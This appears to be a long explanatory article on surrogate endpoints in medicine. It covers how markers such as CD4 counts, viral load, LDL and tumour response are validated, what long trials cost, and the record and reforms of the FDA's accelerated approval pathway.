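The FDA's account of its standard has changed, according to the Federation. Officials used to say that traditional approvals based on surrogates usually rested on at least a meta-analysis of trials. More recently they have described a range of evidence that includes biological mechanism, population studies and trial data. The broader standard is reasonable for rare diseases, where a meta-analysis may be impossible, but it means a "validated" marker need not have passed any of the statistical tests described here.

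### Why validation may not carry over to a new drug class

Prentice defined a surrogate only relative to the treatments being compared. He wrote that blood pressure might serve for comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing cholesterol drugs. Freedman and colleagues likewise thought that a marker validated for one treatment could be used for others only if those treatments were believed to affect the disease through the same pathway. The assumption of a shared pathway is a judgement about biology and can be wrong, as it would have been for torcetrapib and LDL.

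Recent statistical work tries to estimate the risk instead of assuming that an old relationship will hold. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) starts with one completed study and asks what would happen if the link between marker and outcome in the next study were somewhat different. With only one study to learn from, researchers have to guess how different it might be. Hsiao and Parast use several completed studies to estimate this from the data:

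1. They fit a curve for each arm that relates the marker to the outcome, and measure how much the curves vary between studies.
2. They generate many plausible curves for the new study, with about the same amount of variation.
3. They combine these curves with the marker levels observed in the new study to predict the treatment's effect on the outcome.
4. They count how often the predicted effect is harmful. That share is their estimate of the probability of the paradox, given that the treatment improved the marker.

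One of their simulations shows how validation can fail even when the average curves stay the same. Higher levels of the marker are better. In the earlier studies it averaged 3 in untreated patients and 4 in treated ones. In the new study it averaged 4.75 and 5.25, so the treatment still improved the marker, but the probability of harm was about 59%.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An untreated patient's outcome score equals the marker, and a treated patient's score is 2.5 plus 0.4 times the marker. In the earlier studies, treatment raises the average score from 3 to 4.1. In the new study, it lowers the average from 4.75 to 4.6, because the treatment helps patients with low marker levels and harms those with high ones. A study that enrols healthier patients can therefore reverse the result even if the drug and the biology stay the same.

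The method works less well on real data. Hsiao and Parast applied it to schizophrenia trials of risperidone, using a short symptom scale as a surrogate for a longer one and treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study. For one psychiatrist, the drug had looked better on the short scale and worse on the long one. The estimated probability of harm was 0.15 for that psychiatrist, compared with 0.02 for one whose patients had improved on both scales. The difference is in the right direction, but the standard errors were over 0.3, so it could easily be chance. Each psychiatrist had so few patients that the conflicting results on the two scales could be chance too.

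Prediction is even harder for a new class of drugs. The method estimates how much the relationship varies across completed trials and assumes that it will vary similarly in the next one. If all the completed trials tested statins, their variation shows how much statin trials differ from one another, but not what a drug with a new mechanism will do to blood pressure or the adrenal glands. More statin trials would narrow the prediction interval without making it any more reliable for the new drug.

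Trials from several drug classes are therefore better evidence than the same number from one class. Analysts can leave out one class at a time, fit the line to the rest, and see whether the missing class falls where the line predicts. LDL does well on a rough version of this test because drugs acting on five different pathways have succeeded, although torcetrapib would have failed it. A marker that predicts correctly for five out of six classes is a good surrogate by most standards, but patients who take the next new drug still bear the risk that the marker is wrong about it.

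Differences between patients can cause similar trouble within a single class. Li and Wei (2026), in *SurroPilot*, argue that a marker validated for a whole population may work in one subgroup and fail in another. *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework* (2026) gives the example of gefitinib, a lung cancer drug for which the link between tumour shrinkage and survival appears to differ between subgroups. The problem arises when the same improvement in the marker benefits some patients more than others. A drug can work better in some patients without causing this problem, as long as their markers improve more too.

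Researchers have begun to use the predictions of AI models as surrogates, which raises the same question about new treatments. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that learns from untreated patients to predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram. Researchers then compare its predictions before and after treatment. Even if the model is accurate in untreated patients, the comparison works only if the treatment's effect on heart failure shows up in the electrocardiogram in a way the model has learned to recognise. Dean and colleagues note that nobody can test this without outcomes from treated patients. Where the assumption is doubtful, they propose tracking the real outcome in a small number of treated patients and using the results to correct the model's estimate for everyone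 else.

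## Where fast markers worked and what waiting costs

People who defend surrogates point to the patients who die waiting. Researchers can count the deaths from a harmful drug approved on a bad surrogate in a later trial, as they did in CAST, but nobody can count the deaths that occur because a good drug arrived years late or was never developed because the trial would have taken too long.

AIDS made the harm of waiting hard to ignore. According to Treatment Action Group's *the cycles of history*, many scientists and activists hoped from early in the epidemic for a marker that could replace illness and death as the measure of a drug. CD4 counts turned out to be a poor marker. Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, was much better, and using it made the drugs that turned the epidemic around available sooner.

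### CD4 counts and the Concorde trial

People with HIV develop AIDS when they have too few CD4 cells to fight infections. Zidovudine, the first HIV drug, blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself. In its first placebo-controlled trial, it reduced deaths among very ill patients within about four months. Doctors hoped it would do more for people who started before they had symptoms, and they could check quickly by measuring CD4 counts.

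Some researchers were wary. Pink Sheet's *SURROGATE ENDPOINTS FOR AIDS DRUGS* reports that Fleming cited CAST as a warning, and that Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, said no marker in HIV infection correlated with survival, though the CD4 count was the best available.

Concorde, a British, Irish and French trial, tested early treatment in 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms. Investigators randomly assigned them to start zidovudine immediately, or to take placebo and start zidovudine when they became ill. From October 1989 doctors could also give the drug to patients whose CD4 counts stayed low. Almost half of the deferred group eventually took it, but mostly late. Before developing symptoms, the immediate group spent 81% of the time on zidovudine and the deferred group 16%. The Concorde Coordinating Committee (1994), in *Concorde*, gave these results after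 a median of 3.3 years:

| | Immediate (877 patients) | Deferred (872 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median change in CD4 count at 3 months (cells per microlitre) | +20 | −9 |
| AIDS or death | 176 | 171 |
| Death from any cause | 96 | 76 |
| Stopped the trial capsules because of side effects | 99 | 38 |

The risk ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.24) for AIDS or death and 1.26 (0.93 to 1.70) for death alone. The extra deaths could be due to chance, but a large survival benefit is very unlikely.

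The gap of about 30 cells lasted at least three years, but it came from a single early gain. After the first six months, counts fell at least as fast in the immediate group as in the deferred group. Fewer patients in the immediate group developed symptoms in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. Two American trials had found that zidovudine delayed AIDS, but they followed patients for only about a year on average, so they could have measured the benefit before it faded. The Concorde investigators warned that if they had treated CD4 counts as decisive, they might have stopped the trial early with a false positive result.

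*CD4 cell count as a surrogate endpoint in HIV clinical trials* (1998) pooled 15 American trials and found that the change in CD4 count at six months explained 16% of the treatments' effect on AIDS or death (interval 7 to 26%). It also found that when two treatments differed by 30 or 40 cells, a clinical difference was very likely. The difference in Concorde was at the edge of that range, so a regulator using this rule could easily have approved early use of zidovudine.

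The marker's weakness was clearer with interleukin-2, because it raises CD4 counts without attacking the virus. NEJM Clinician reports that in a trial of 1,695 patients on HIV drugs, those who also took interleukin-2 averaged 53 more CD4 cells over a median of 7.6 years. Neither this trial nor another in patients with higher counts found any clinical benefit.

### Why viral load did better

By the mid-1990s, laboratories could measure viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in a patient's blood. Researchers usually express changes in viral load in logs, where a fall of one log is a tenfold reduction.

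*Prognosis in HIV-1 infection predicted by the quantity of virus in plasma* (1996) followed 180 men for more than ten years and found that viral load predicted AIDS and death better than CD4 counts did. This showed only that viral load was a good prognostic marker; the evidence from treatment came from trials whose investigators had kept frozen blood samples. *Changes in plasma HIV RNA levels and CD4+ lymphocyte counts* (O'Brien, Hartigan and colleagues, 1997) examined one of these trials and found that each half-log fall in viral load over six months went with a one-third lower risk of AIDS. It concluded that an adequate response was a fall of at least half a log, or about 68%, that lasted at least six months.

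By that standard, zidovudine alone was a weak drug. In a trial of people with CD4 counts between 200 and 500, it reduced viral load by only 0.26 logs (45%) after eight weeks, whereas zidovudine plus didanosine, a similar drug, reduced it by 0.93 logs (88%). With viral load measurements, doctors would probably not have expected much from early zidovudine.

Viral load also shows when a drug stops working. HIV mutates quickly, and resistant virus soon replaces the virus that a single drug suppresses. O'Brien's group followed 70 treated patients for longer, and those whose viral load returned to its starting level within six months were about four times as likely to progress to AIDS as the others.

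Viral load is also the better marker on biological grounds. The virus causes the loss of CD4 cells, and HIV drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so viral load measures the step through which these drugs help. CD4 counts can rise for other reasons, as with interleukin-2. The Concorde investigators suggested that zidovudine might just have moved poorly functioning cells into the blood.

The statistical evidence was more mixed than this account suggests. *An evaluation of HIV RNA and CD4 cell count as surrogates* (Aboulker, 1999) used samples from 1,280 participants in Delta, a trial that compared zidovudine alone with two combinations. Zidovudine plus didanosine reduced the rate of progression by 43% compared with zidovudine alone. Adjusting for CD4 counts shrank the reduction to 29%, while adjusting for viral load made the combination appear to increase the rate by 66%. CD4 counts therefore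 "explained" about 39% of the benefit and viral load about 190%. Taken literally, the viral load result implies that the fall in virus should have cut progression by about two thirds, much more than the 43% observed. In pooled data from 16 trials of the older drugs, only the difference in CD4 counts still predicted the difference in clinical outcomes once the analysis included both markers.

Much stronger drugs, called protease inhibitors, soon provided a better test. Hammer (1997) notes that they moved both markers further than any earlier drug had. The FDA approved one of them, indinavir, in March 1996 based on those markers. About 11 months later, researchers stopped a trial of 1,156 patients early because adding indinavir to two older drugs had cut the rate of AIDS or death from 11% to 6%. US deaths from HIV fell from about 43,000 in 1995 to about 16,500 in 1997. The CDC, the US public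 health agency, linked the new treatments to large falls in infections, hospital stays and deaths.

For indinavir, the surrogate saved about a year, at a time when tens of thousands of Americans were dying of AIDS annually. Viral load also let researchers compare drug combinations quickly and let doctors see within weeks that a patient's treatment was failing. In Murray, Elashoff and colleagues (1999), *The use of plasma HIV RNA as a study endpoint*, FDA staff reexamined the trials and found that larger and longer-lasting falls in viral load were associated with lower risks of AIDS and death. But Gilbert, DeGruttola and colleagues (2001), in *Virologic and regimen termination surrogate end points in AIDS clinical trials*, point out that viral load doesn't always capture toxic effects, or resistance that uses up a patient's future treatment options.

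### Blood pressure, LDL and hepatitis C

Blood pressure has the broadest support. In 2009 Malcolm Law and colleagues pooled 147 trials with 464,000 people and found that, for the same fall in pressure, the five main classes of drug prevented about the same number of strokes and heart attacks, with small exceptions. But in ALLHAT, a large American trial, patients taking doxazosin, a drug from another class, developed heart failure about twice as often as patients taking an older diuretic, although their systolic pressure was only 2 or 3 mmHg higher.

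In 2016, Michael Silverman and colleagues compared treatments that lower LDL cholesterol across 49 trials. A 38.7 mg/dl fall in LDL reduced major vascular events by 23% with statins and by 25% with other treatments, including diet and drugs that work in the gut. These treatments all make the liver remove more LDL from the blood, so they are less independent than they look. Hormone therapy after the menopause is an exception. In a trial of 2,763 women with heart disease, it lowered LDL by 11% compared with placebo, but about as many women had a heart attack or died of coronary disease on hormones (172) as on placebo (176).

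Hepatitis C damages the liver over decades, so *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* lists it among the infections whose clinical outcomes accumulate too slowly for convenient trials. Doctors instead count patients as cured if they have no detectable virus 12 weeks after treatment ends. In a 2012 study of 530 patients with advanced liver scarring who took interferon, 9% of those cured and 26% of the others died within ten years. As in CAST, the patients who responded may have been healthier to begin with. Observational studies of newer drugs, which attack the virus directly, also found fewer deaths. No large randomised trial has confirmed this, but eliminating the cause of a disease is an unusually strong reason to expect fewer deaths.

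Even a cure leaves some risk. About 5% of the cured patients in the 2012 study developed liver cancer within ten years. Reducing the virus without curing the infection may not help at all. In a trial of 1,050 patients whom earlier treatment had failed to cure, years of low-dose interferon lowered their viral load but did not slow their liver disease.

### The research companies don't do

Surrogates may also change which drugs companies try to develop. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they test a drug in people, so each extra year of trials leaves one year less to sell the drug without competition. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) argue that this pushes companies towards diseases that kill quickly, because trials that count deaths finish sooner. They contrast a 3-year trial in advanced prostate cancer,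 which a company sponsored, with an 18-year trial in early prostate cancer, which the government funded.

To test the idea, they matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 patient groups, defined by cancer type and stage. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, where five-year survival was about 10%, and about 6,000 for cancers that had not, where it was about 70%. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

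Budish and colleagues compared blood cancers with solid tumours to check whether this pattern only reflects fewer scientific opportunities in early cancers. The FDA has long accepted blood counts and bone marrow tests as surrogates in leukaemia. In the study's sample, 92% of drug approvals for blood cancers were based on surrogates, compared with 53% for other cancers. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than solid tumours with the same survival rate, and the number of trials did not fall as survival rose.

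A government would also prefer quicker projects, so the study compared publicly and privately funded trials. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 9% and the number of privately funded trials by about 13%. That suggests companies avoid long trials more than the public interest would justify, although the registry did not record the sponsor for about half of the trials.

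### The estimate of 890,000 life-years

Budish and colleagues estimated what the long trials cost patients in four steps:

1. They compared how five-year survival improved between 1973 and 2003 in blood cancers and in solid tumours.
2. They calculated how much better patients with solid tumours would have done if their survival had improved as it did in blood cancers with the same starting rate. The average gap was 13.2 percentage points.
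3. They converted the gap into years of life. In their data, going from 0 to 100% five-year survival was worth 8.1 years, so 13.2 points came to 1.07 years per patient.
4. They repeated this for each type and stage of solid tumour and multiplied by the number of Americans diagnosed in 2003.

The total was about 890,000 life-years for that one year's patients, worth $89 billion at $100,000 per life-year. The 95% confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, or roughly 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. Budish and colleagues call the estimate "rough at best".

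Its main assumption is that blood cancers and solid tumours would have progressed alike if their trials had been equally quick. The two did have similar numbers of trials where survival was poor and a surrogate saved little time, but this only rules out an advantage that all blood cancers share. If science happened to move faster in the blood cancers with longer survival, the method would count that progress as an effect of the surrogates. Chronic myeloid leukaemia is a plausible example. A single abnormal protein drives it, and imatinib, which blocks that protein, greatly improved survival after its approval in 2001.

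The calculation also holds only if solid tumours have surrogates as good as those for leukaemia. Blood and marrow tests measure leukaemia directly, whereas about half of the cancer surrogates that Prasad's group reviewed correlated only weakly with survival. Some of the extra research on blood cancers may also have displaced research on other cancers, in which case shortening every trial would not increase research on every cancer by the same amount.

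A more obvious objection, that earlier diagnosis can raise five-year survival without anyone living longer, is weak. Screening expanded mainly for solid tumours such as breast and prostate cancer, which would have made the gap look smaller, and the pattern was similar when Budish and colleagues used changes in mortality instead. There is good evidence that long trials discourage research, and the harm is probably large, but the 890,000 figure is closer to what ideal surrogates might have achieved than to what the FDA could have gained by accepting the surrogates it had.

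### Better surrogates or more of them

*Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the American think tank Institute for Progress, argues for building better surrogates. Its main argument is that a validated surrogate helps every company working on a disease, so no single company has enough reason to pay for validation. Academics get more credit for discovering markers than for checking them. It concludes that "not having good surrogates is a policy choice." The paper cites the 112% figure as extra private investment, but the figure also counts publicly funded trials.

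Public funding can help establish surrogate endpoints, as it did for heart disease. Budish and colleagues point out that the Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified blood pressure and LDL as major risk factors. Later trials helped validate both, and companies used them as surrogate endpoints to win approval for most of the drugs credited with reducing deaths from heart disease.

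The institute also criticises the FDA for demanding the most evidence for new surrogates while rarely re-examining old ones. In 2013, a group of researchers began seeking FDA qualification of bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials. They did not succeed until December 2025, although the trials they needed had already measured bone density. Only four other surrogates were going through the same programme at the time.

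The main reply is that a false surrogate attracts research as well as a good one. Budish and colleagues acknowledge that an invalid surrogate could increase investment without improving survival. A company that can sell a drug for shrinking tumours has little reason to prefer one that extends life but shrinks them less. A false surrogate can lead to large trials even when regulators don't accept it. Companies enrolled more than 73,000 people in the four large trials of CETP inhibitors, which raise HDL. The institute concedes the point for amyloid, calling the FDA's 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that cleared amyloid from the brain, a "years-long detour for the field".

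Accepting a surrogate too early can also keep researchers from collecting the evidence needed to validate it. In a 1990 trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35% over four years. It did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women taking it had three times as many other fractures as those on placebo. Researchers could qualify bone density as a surrogate in 2025 only because trials of later drugs had counted fractures. If companies had been able to sell those drugs on bone density alone, they would have had much less reason to count fractures.

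## Accelerated approval: the rule, its record and the dispute

Accelerated approval is a US compromise between getting drugs to patients quickly and finding out whether they work. The FDA lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. The compromise works only if companies finish the trials and the FDA acts on the results, and for many years both steps often took far too long.

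### From surrogate to confirmation

The FDA issued the regulation in December 1992 to speed up access to HIV drugs, and Congress wrote it into law in 1997. Today 85% of accelerated approvals go to cancer drugs, according to Fortune (2024). The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guide for companies, describes the process:

1. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments.
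2. The company shows that the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. An early clinical measure, such as short-term relief in a chronic disease, can sometimes serve instead.
3. By the day of approval, the FDA sets conditions for the confirmatory trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date.
4. The company sells the drug with a label that describes the uncertainty about its benefit, and reports on the trial about every 180 days.
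5. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular (traditional) one. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

The law sets no numerical threshold for "reasonably likely". The FDA judges this from the biology of the disease and whatever data exist. For rare diseases there are often no trials of other drugs to learn from, so the FDA relies more on animal experiments and studies of how the disease progresses.

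Accelerated approval has the same legal standard of effectiveness as regular approval, so the FDA should be confident that the drug changes the marker and uncertain only about what this means for patients. But many of the studies are small and have no comparison group. The lack of a comparison group matters less for tumour shrinkage, because tumours rarely shrink without treatment, but a study without one can't show whether a drug delays progression or death.

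The judgement can go wrong, as it did with a drug for sickle cell disease. The guide lists a rise in haemoglobin of more than 1 gram per decilitre as a surrogate that the FDA has accepted for the disease. Voxelotor, which raises haemoglobin, received accelerated approval in 2019. Later data showed more painful crises and a higher risk of death in patients taking it, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review for an American institute that assesses whether drugs are worth their price. Pfizer withdrew voxelotor in September 2024, three months before the FDA published the guide.

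The confirmatory trial usually measures a clinical outcome, but it doesn't have to. For HIV drugs, the FDA used to grant accelerated approval on 24 weeks of viral load results and accept 48 weeks as confirmation. In cancer, companies often run the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease. One trial can also support both accelerated approval and confirmation. Researchers analyse the marker early, then follow the same patients to measure survival, keeping the interim survival results secret.

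### The 2022 reforms

By 2022, 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates, according to federal inspectors cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion on such drugs in four years. Some companies had not finalised a protocol or enrolled any patients more than a year after approval, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*.

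Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). It lets the FDA require a company to start the confirmatory trial before approval, and created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The company can still appeal in writing, meet the FDA commissioner or a deputy, and ask for an advisory committee if none has considered the matter, and the public can comment. The FDA expects 30 days to be enough for submitting appeals and comments.

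Companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals. Under the old procedure, the FDA took 11 months to withdraw bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer and 30 months to withdraw approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Under the new procedure, it took seven months to withdraw approval of melphalan flufenamide, a myeloma drug.

A draft guide from January 2025 explains when the FDA considers a confirmatory trial under way. The company must have enrolled its first patients, set a realistic completion date, and shown that it can meet that date, RAPS reports. The FDA had already begun to enforce the idea. In 2024 it refused to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug, because the confirmatory trials were not far enough along, according to pharmaphorum's *Study points to weaknesses in FDA accelerated approval path*.

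The FDA still makes exceptions. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease of the heart and muscles that affects fewer than 150 Americans, although the company did not have to begin enrolling patients in a confirmatory trial until early 2026. By May 2026 the FDA had not published a final version of its main guide (Clinical Leader, 2026). The law gives the agency its new powers whether or not the guide is final, but companies have to guess how often it will make exceptions.

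### How many approvals trials have confirmed

The proportion of approvals that the FDA converts is fairly stable across studies:

| What the study counted | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 167 cancer approvals, 1992–2022 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 46 cancer approvals, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| 178,708 Medicare patients given newly approved cancer drugs, 2012–2020 | 80% | 17% | 3% |

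The first row comes from *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, which followed the approvals until August 2024. The last row gives shares of patients, so widely used drugs count for more.

The FDA can convert an accelerated approval without a trial showing that patients live longer or better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined the 46 approvals in the second row, all with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 of them, but only 20 of the 46 (43%) had evidence that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

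The FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation, which explains much of the gap. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that the FDA granted 129 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2013 to 2023 and had converted 48 of them to regular approval. It based 19 conversions on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival and 7 on tumour response, and one followed a negative trial. According to RAPS, all 7 conversions based on tumour response came in 2021–2023, out of 19 conversions in that period.

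Some of the drugs in the other 57% of approvals may still benefit patients. Seven of the 46 still had trials in progress, and some completed trials may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. But the 43% could also be too high. For the seven with unfinished trials, the researchers relied on whatever survival and quality-of-life data were already available, according to OncLive.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, counted the Medicare patients who received a drug between its accelerated approval and the FDA's later decision, and used survival results from the trials to model how much longer those patients lived. About 45% had taken drugs with a proven survival benefit. The estimated total gain was about 76,000 life-years, or around five months per patient. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, about $263,000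 per life-year.

Three of the 90 approvals in the study accounted for 68% of the life-years: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. Critics can argue that the FDA could have approved these three early and made the rest wait. Supporters can reply that nobody knew beforehand which drugs would succeed. Both arguments have some merit, because a large effect on the surrogate is an encouraging but unreliable sign that a drug will succeed.

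Drugs that extend survival also tend to reach regular approval sooner. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, they took a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others. A long delay is therefore a bad sign. Large benefits show up sooner, and companies may also be slower to test drugs they have doubts about.

The process seems to be getting faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to conversion for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years. If these periods refer to when the FDA first approved the drugs, some of the improvement is an artefact, because a drug approved in 2021 could enter the average only if the FDA reached a decision within three years. But the FDA has clearly become more willing to withdraw cancer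 approvals. It withdrew six between 1999 and 2021, and has withdrawn 25 since.

Accelerated approval at least comes with a duty to confirm the drug's benefit. Most of the approvals in Shkabari's 2026 *JAMA* study were regular approvals for new uses, which don't carry the same duty, and the headline in RAPS was about the "underutilization" of accelerated approval. FDA figures for 2025 show the same pattern. Accelerated approval went to 8 of 17 new cancer drugs, but only 1 of 38 new uses for existing drugs. A company that gets a regular approval on the same surrogate faces fewer demands than one that gets accelerated approval, although the usual complaint is that accelerated approval is too lenient.

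### When slower progression doesn't mean longer survival

A cancer drug can delay progression without extending life, and a few such drugs may have shortened it. The clearest warning came from BELLINI, a trial of venetoclax in 291 patients whose multiple myeloma had returned or resisted treatment. All of them took two standard drugs, and investigators randomly assigned two thirds to add venetoclax and the rest to add a placebo. Venetoclax increased the median time to progression or death from 11.5 to 22.4 months. It also left 13% of patients with no detectable cancer cells, compared with 1% on placebo. FDA advisers later backed this measure, called minimal residual disease, for accelerated approval in myeloma.

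But by the first analysis 21% of the patients on venetoclax had died, compared with 11% on placebo. Eight patients on venetoclax and none on placebo had died of infections during treatment. In March 2019 the FDA stopped trials of venetoclax in myeloma from enrolling new patients.

The hazard ratio for death was 2.03 (confidence interval 1.04 to 3.95), based on only about 50 deaths. With longer follow-up, it fell to 1.19 (0.80 to 1.77). So it is unclear whether venetoclax shortened lives overall, but the trial provides little evidence that it lengthened them. Patients with one chromosome abnormality appeared to do much better on the drug, but the trial included only 35 of them.

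PI3K inhibitors, which block an enzyme that many blood cancers need to grow, gave regulators more reason for concern. The FDA approved four of them between 2014 and 2021, mostly on tumour response or progression-free survival. In 2016 Gilead stopped several trials that added one of them, idelalisib, to other treatments. In the three that regulators examined, the death rates were 8% with idelalisib against 3% without it, 8% against 6%, and 5% against 1%. Serious infections were a major cause of these deaths. The hazard ratio for death in the first of the three trials was 3.34, with a confidence interval of 1.08 to 10.39.

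The DUO trial compared another PI3K inhibitor, duvelisib, with an older antibody in 319 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. Duvelisib delayed progression, but after five years of follow-up, median survival was 52 months on duvelisib and 63 on the antibody. Many patients on the antibody switched to duvelisib when their disease progressed, which complicates the survival comparison.

These trials compared progression and survival in the same patients (figures are hazard ratios, with 95% confidence intervals):

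| Trial | Drug | Patients | Progression or death | Death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BELLINI, first analysis | Venetoclax | 291 | 0.63 (0.44–0.90) | 2.03 (1.04–3.95) |
| DUO | Duvelisib | 319 | 0.52 (0.39–0.69) | 1.09 (0.79–1.51) |
| OCEAN | Melphalan flufenamide | 495 | 0.79 (0.64–0.98) | 1.10 (0.85–1.44) |
| HARMONi | Ivonescimab | 438 | 0.52 (0.41–0.66) | 0.79 (0.62–1.01) |

Duvelisib and ivonescimab had the same effect on progression-free survival, but the estimated effect on overall survival was harmful for duvelisib and beneficial for ivonescimab. Kaltenboeck and colleagues write that survival most often worsens when the gain in progression-free survival is small or the drug is very toxic. Toxicity is the better guide of the two, because venetoclax and duvelisib both produced large gains in progression-free survival. Kaltenboeck and colleagues partly blame the habit of giving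 the highest dose patients can tolerate. This made sense for older chemotherapy, where a higher dose killed more of the tumour, but with many newer drugs a higher dose adds side effects without much more benefit.

Only BELLINI's interval for death excludes 1, and only at the first analysis. Small trials can't show whether a drug does moderate harm. If a drug has no effect on survival, a trial with two equal groups needs about 940 deaths for an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase in the death rate. None of these trials enrolled even 500 patients. Still, the pattern across the PI3K inhibitors worried the FDA's outside advisers enough that in April 2022 they voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that the FDA should require randomised trials before approving any more.

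Survival is also an imperfect measure, because a real benefit can be hidden when patients in the control group switch to the new drug. Progression-free survival may matter in itself if a growing tumour causes pain, or if progression means starting a harsher treatment. But a company can check whether delaying progression helps patients by measuring their quality of life. If the drug is toxic, patients may feel worse even while their scans look better.

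### Why trials are harder once a drug is on sale

Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Doctors may begin to treat the drug as standard care and think it unethical to withhold it. The company has less reason to hurry the trial, because it is already selling the drug and a negative result could end those sales.

In 2022 Gilead gave up idelalisib's accelerated approvals for two slow-growing blood cancers, saying it had struggled to enrol patients in the confirmatory trial. Pralatrexate, a lymphoma drug, has been on sale since 2009. Its maker had not started confirmatory trials before approval, and enrolment became harder as doctors adopted the drug. The maker also had to establish a dose for combination treatment, and the drug changed owners in 2019. The current trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

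Makena shows that accelerated approval can affect the result of a confirmatory trial as well as its speed. In the original study, 463 women who had previously given birth prematurely took the drug or a placebo. Of the women on the drug, 36% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011 because fewer premature births should mean healthier babies. The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women and found no benefit. Births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0% of the drug group and 11.5% of the placebo group. Babies died or had serious complications in 5.6% of the drug group and 5.0% of the placebo group.

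By then American doctors were already prescribing Makena widely, so the company had to look abroad for women willing to risk getting a placebo, and only about 23% of the participants were American. The company then argued that the women in PROLONG had a lower risk of premature birth than those who needed the drug in the United States. This objection was reasonable in principle, but the company proposed to keep selling the drug while it did more research. The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020 and completed it in April 2023, after 12 years of sales.

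Starting the confirmatory trial before approval avoids much of this. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, companies largely welcome the requirement because it helps them enrol patients. It is harder on small companies that need income from the drug to pay for the trial. The maker of elamipretide, for example, had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. Requiring the trial first might mean no drug for a disease with fewer than 150 known patients.

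### Aducanumab: a surrogate used after weak clinical results

The FDA already had clinical results for aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that clears amyloid, when it used the surrogate to approve the drug. Biogen had run two large trials and stopped both in March 2019 because they seemed unlikely to succeed. It then analysed the full data and found that the high dose had slowed decline by 22% in one trial and had shown no benefit in the other. The FDA's advisory committee voted against regular approval. In June 2021 the FDA instead granted accelerated approval based on amyloid clearance, and three committee members resigned.

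The critics' reasoning was sound. A surrogate is useful when nobody has measured the outcome. Once two trials have measured the outcome and produced conflicting results, the drug's removal of amyloid adds little evidence of benefit, because it removed amyloid in both. The best defence of the approval is that Alzheimer's patients had few options and one of the trials was encouraging, but the FDA could have asked for a third trial first.

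Biogen first priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Medicare restricted coverage of all amyloid-clearing antibodies while researchers collected more evidence, in effect demanding clinical data that the FDA had not. In 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so the two original trials are still the best evidence on whether it works. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count eight amyloid-clearing antibodies that reached phase 3 trials, of which only lecanemab and donanemab showed signs of slowing decline. Removing amyloid may therefore help somewhat, but it is a poor predictor of whether a particular antibody will slow decline.

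### Decisions in late 2026

In June 2024 the FDA granted accelerated approval to adagrasib plus cetuximab for colorectal cancer with a certain mutation, because tumours had shrunk in 34% of patients in a study without a comparison group. On September 1, 2026 it removed the approval. OncLive's *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab* (2026) gives the results of the confirmatory trial, KRYSTAL-10, which compared the combination with chemotherapy in 461 patients:

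| | Adagrasib plus cetuximab | Chemotherapy | Hazard ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumour response | 47% | 16% | |
| Median progression-free survival | 7.5 months | 8.1 months | 0.89 (0.71–1.13) |
| Median overall survival | 21.6 months | 21.7 months | 0.83 (0.67–1.03) |

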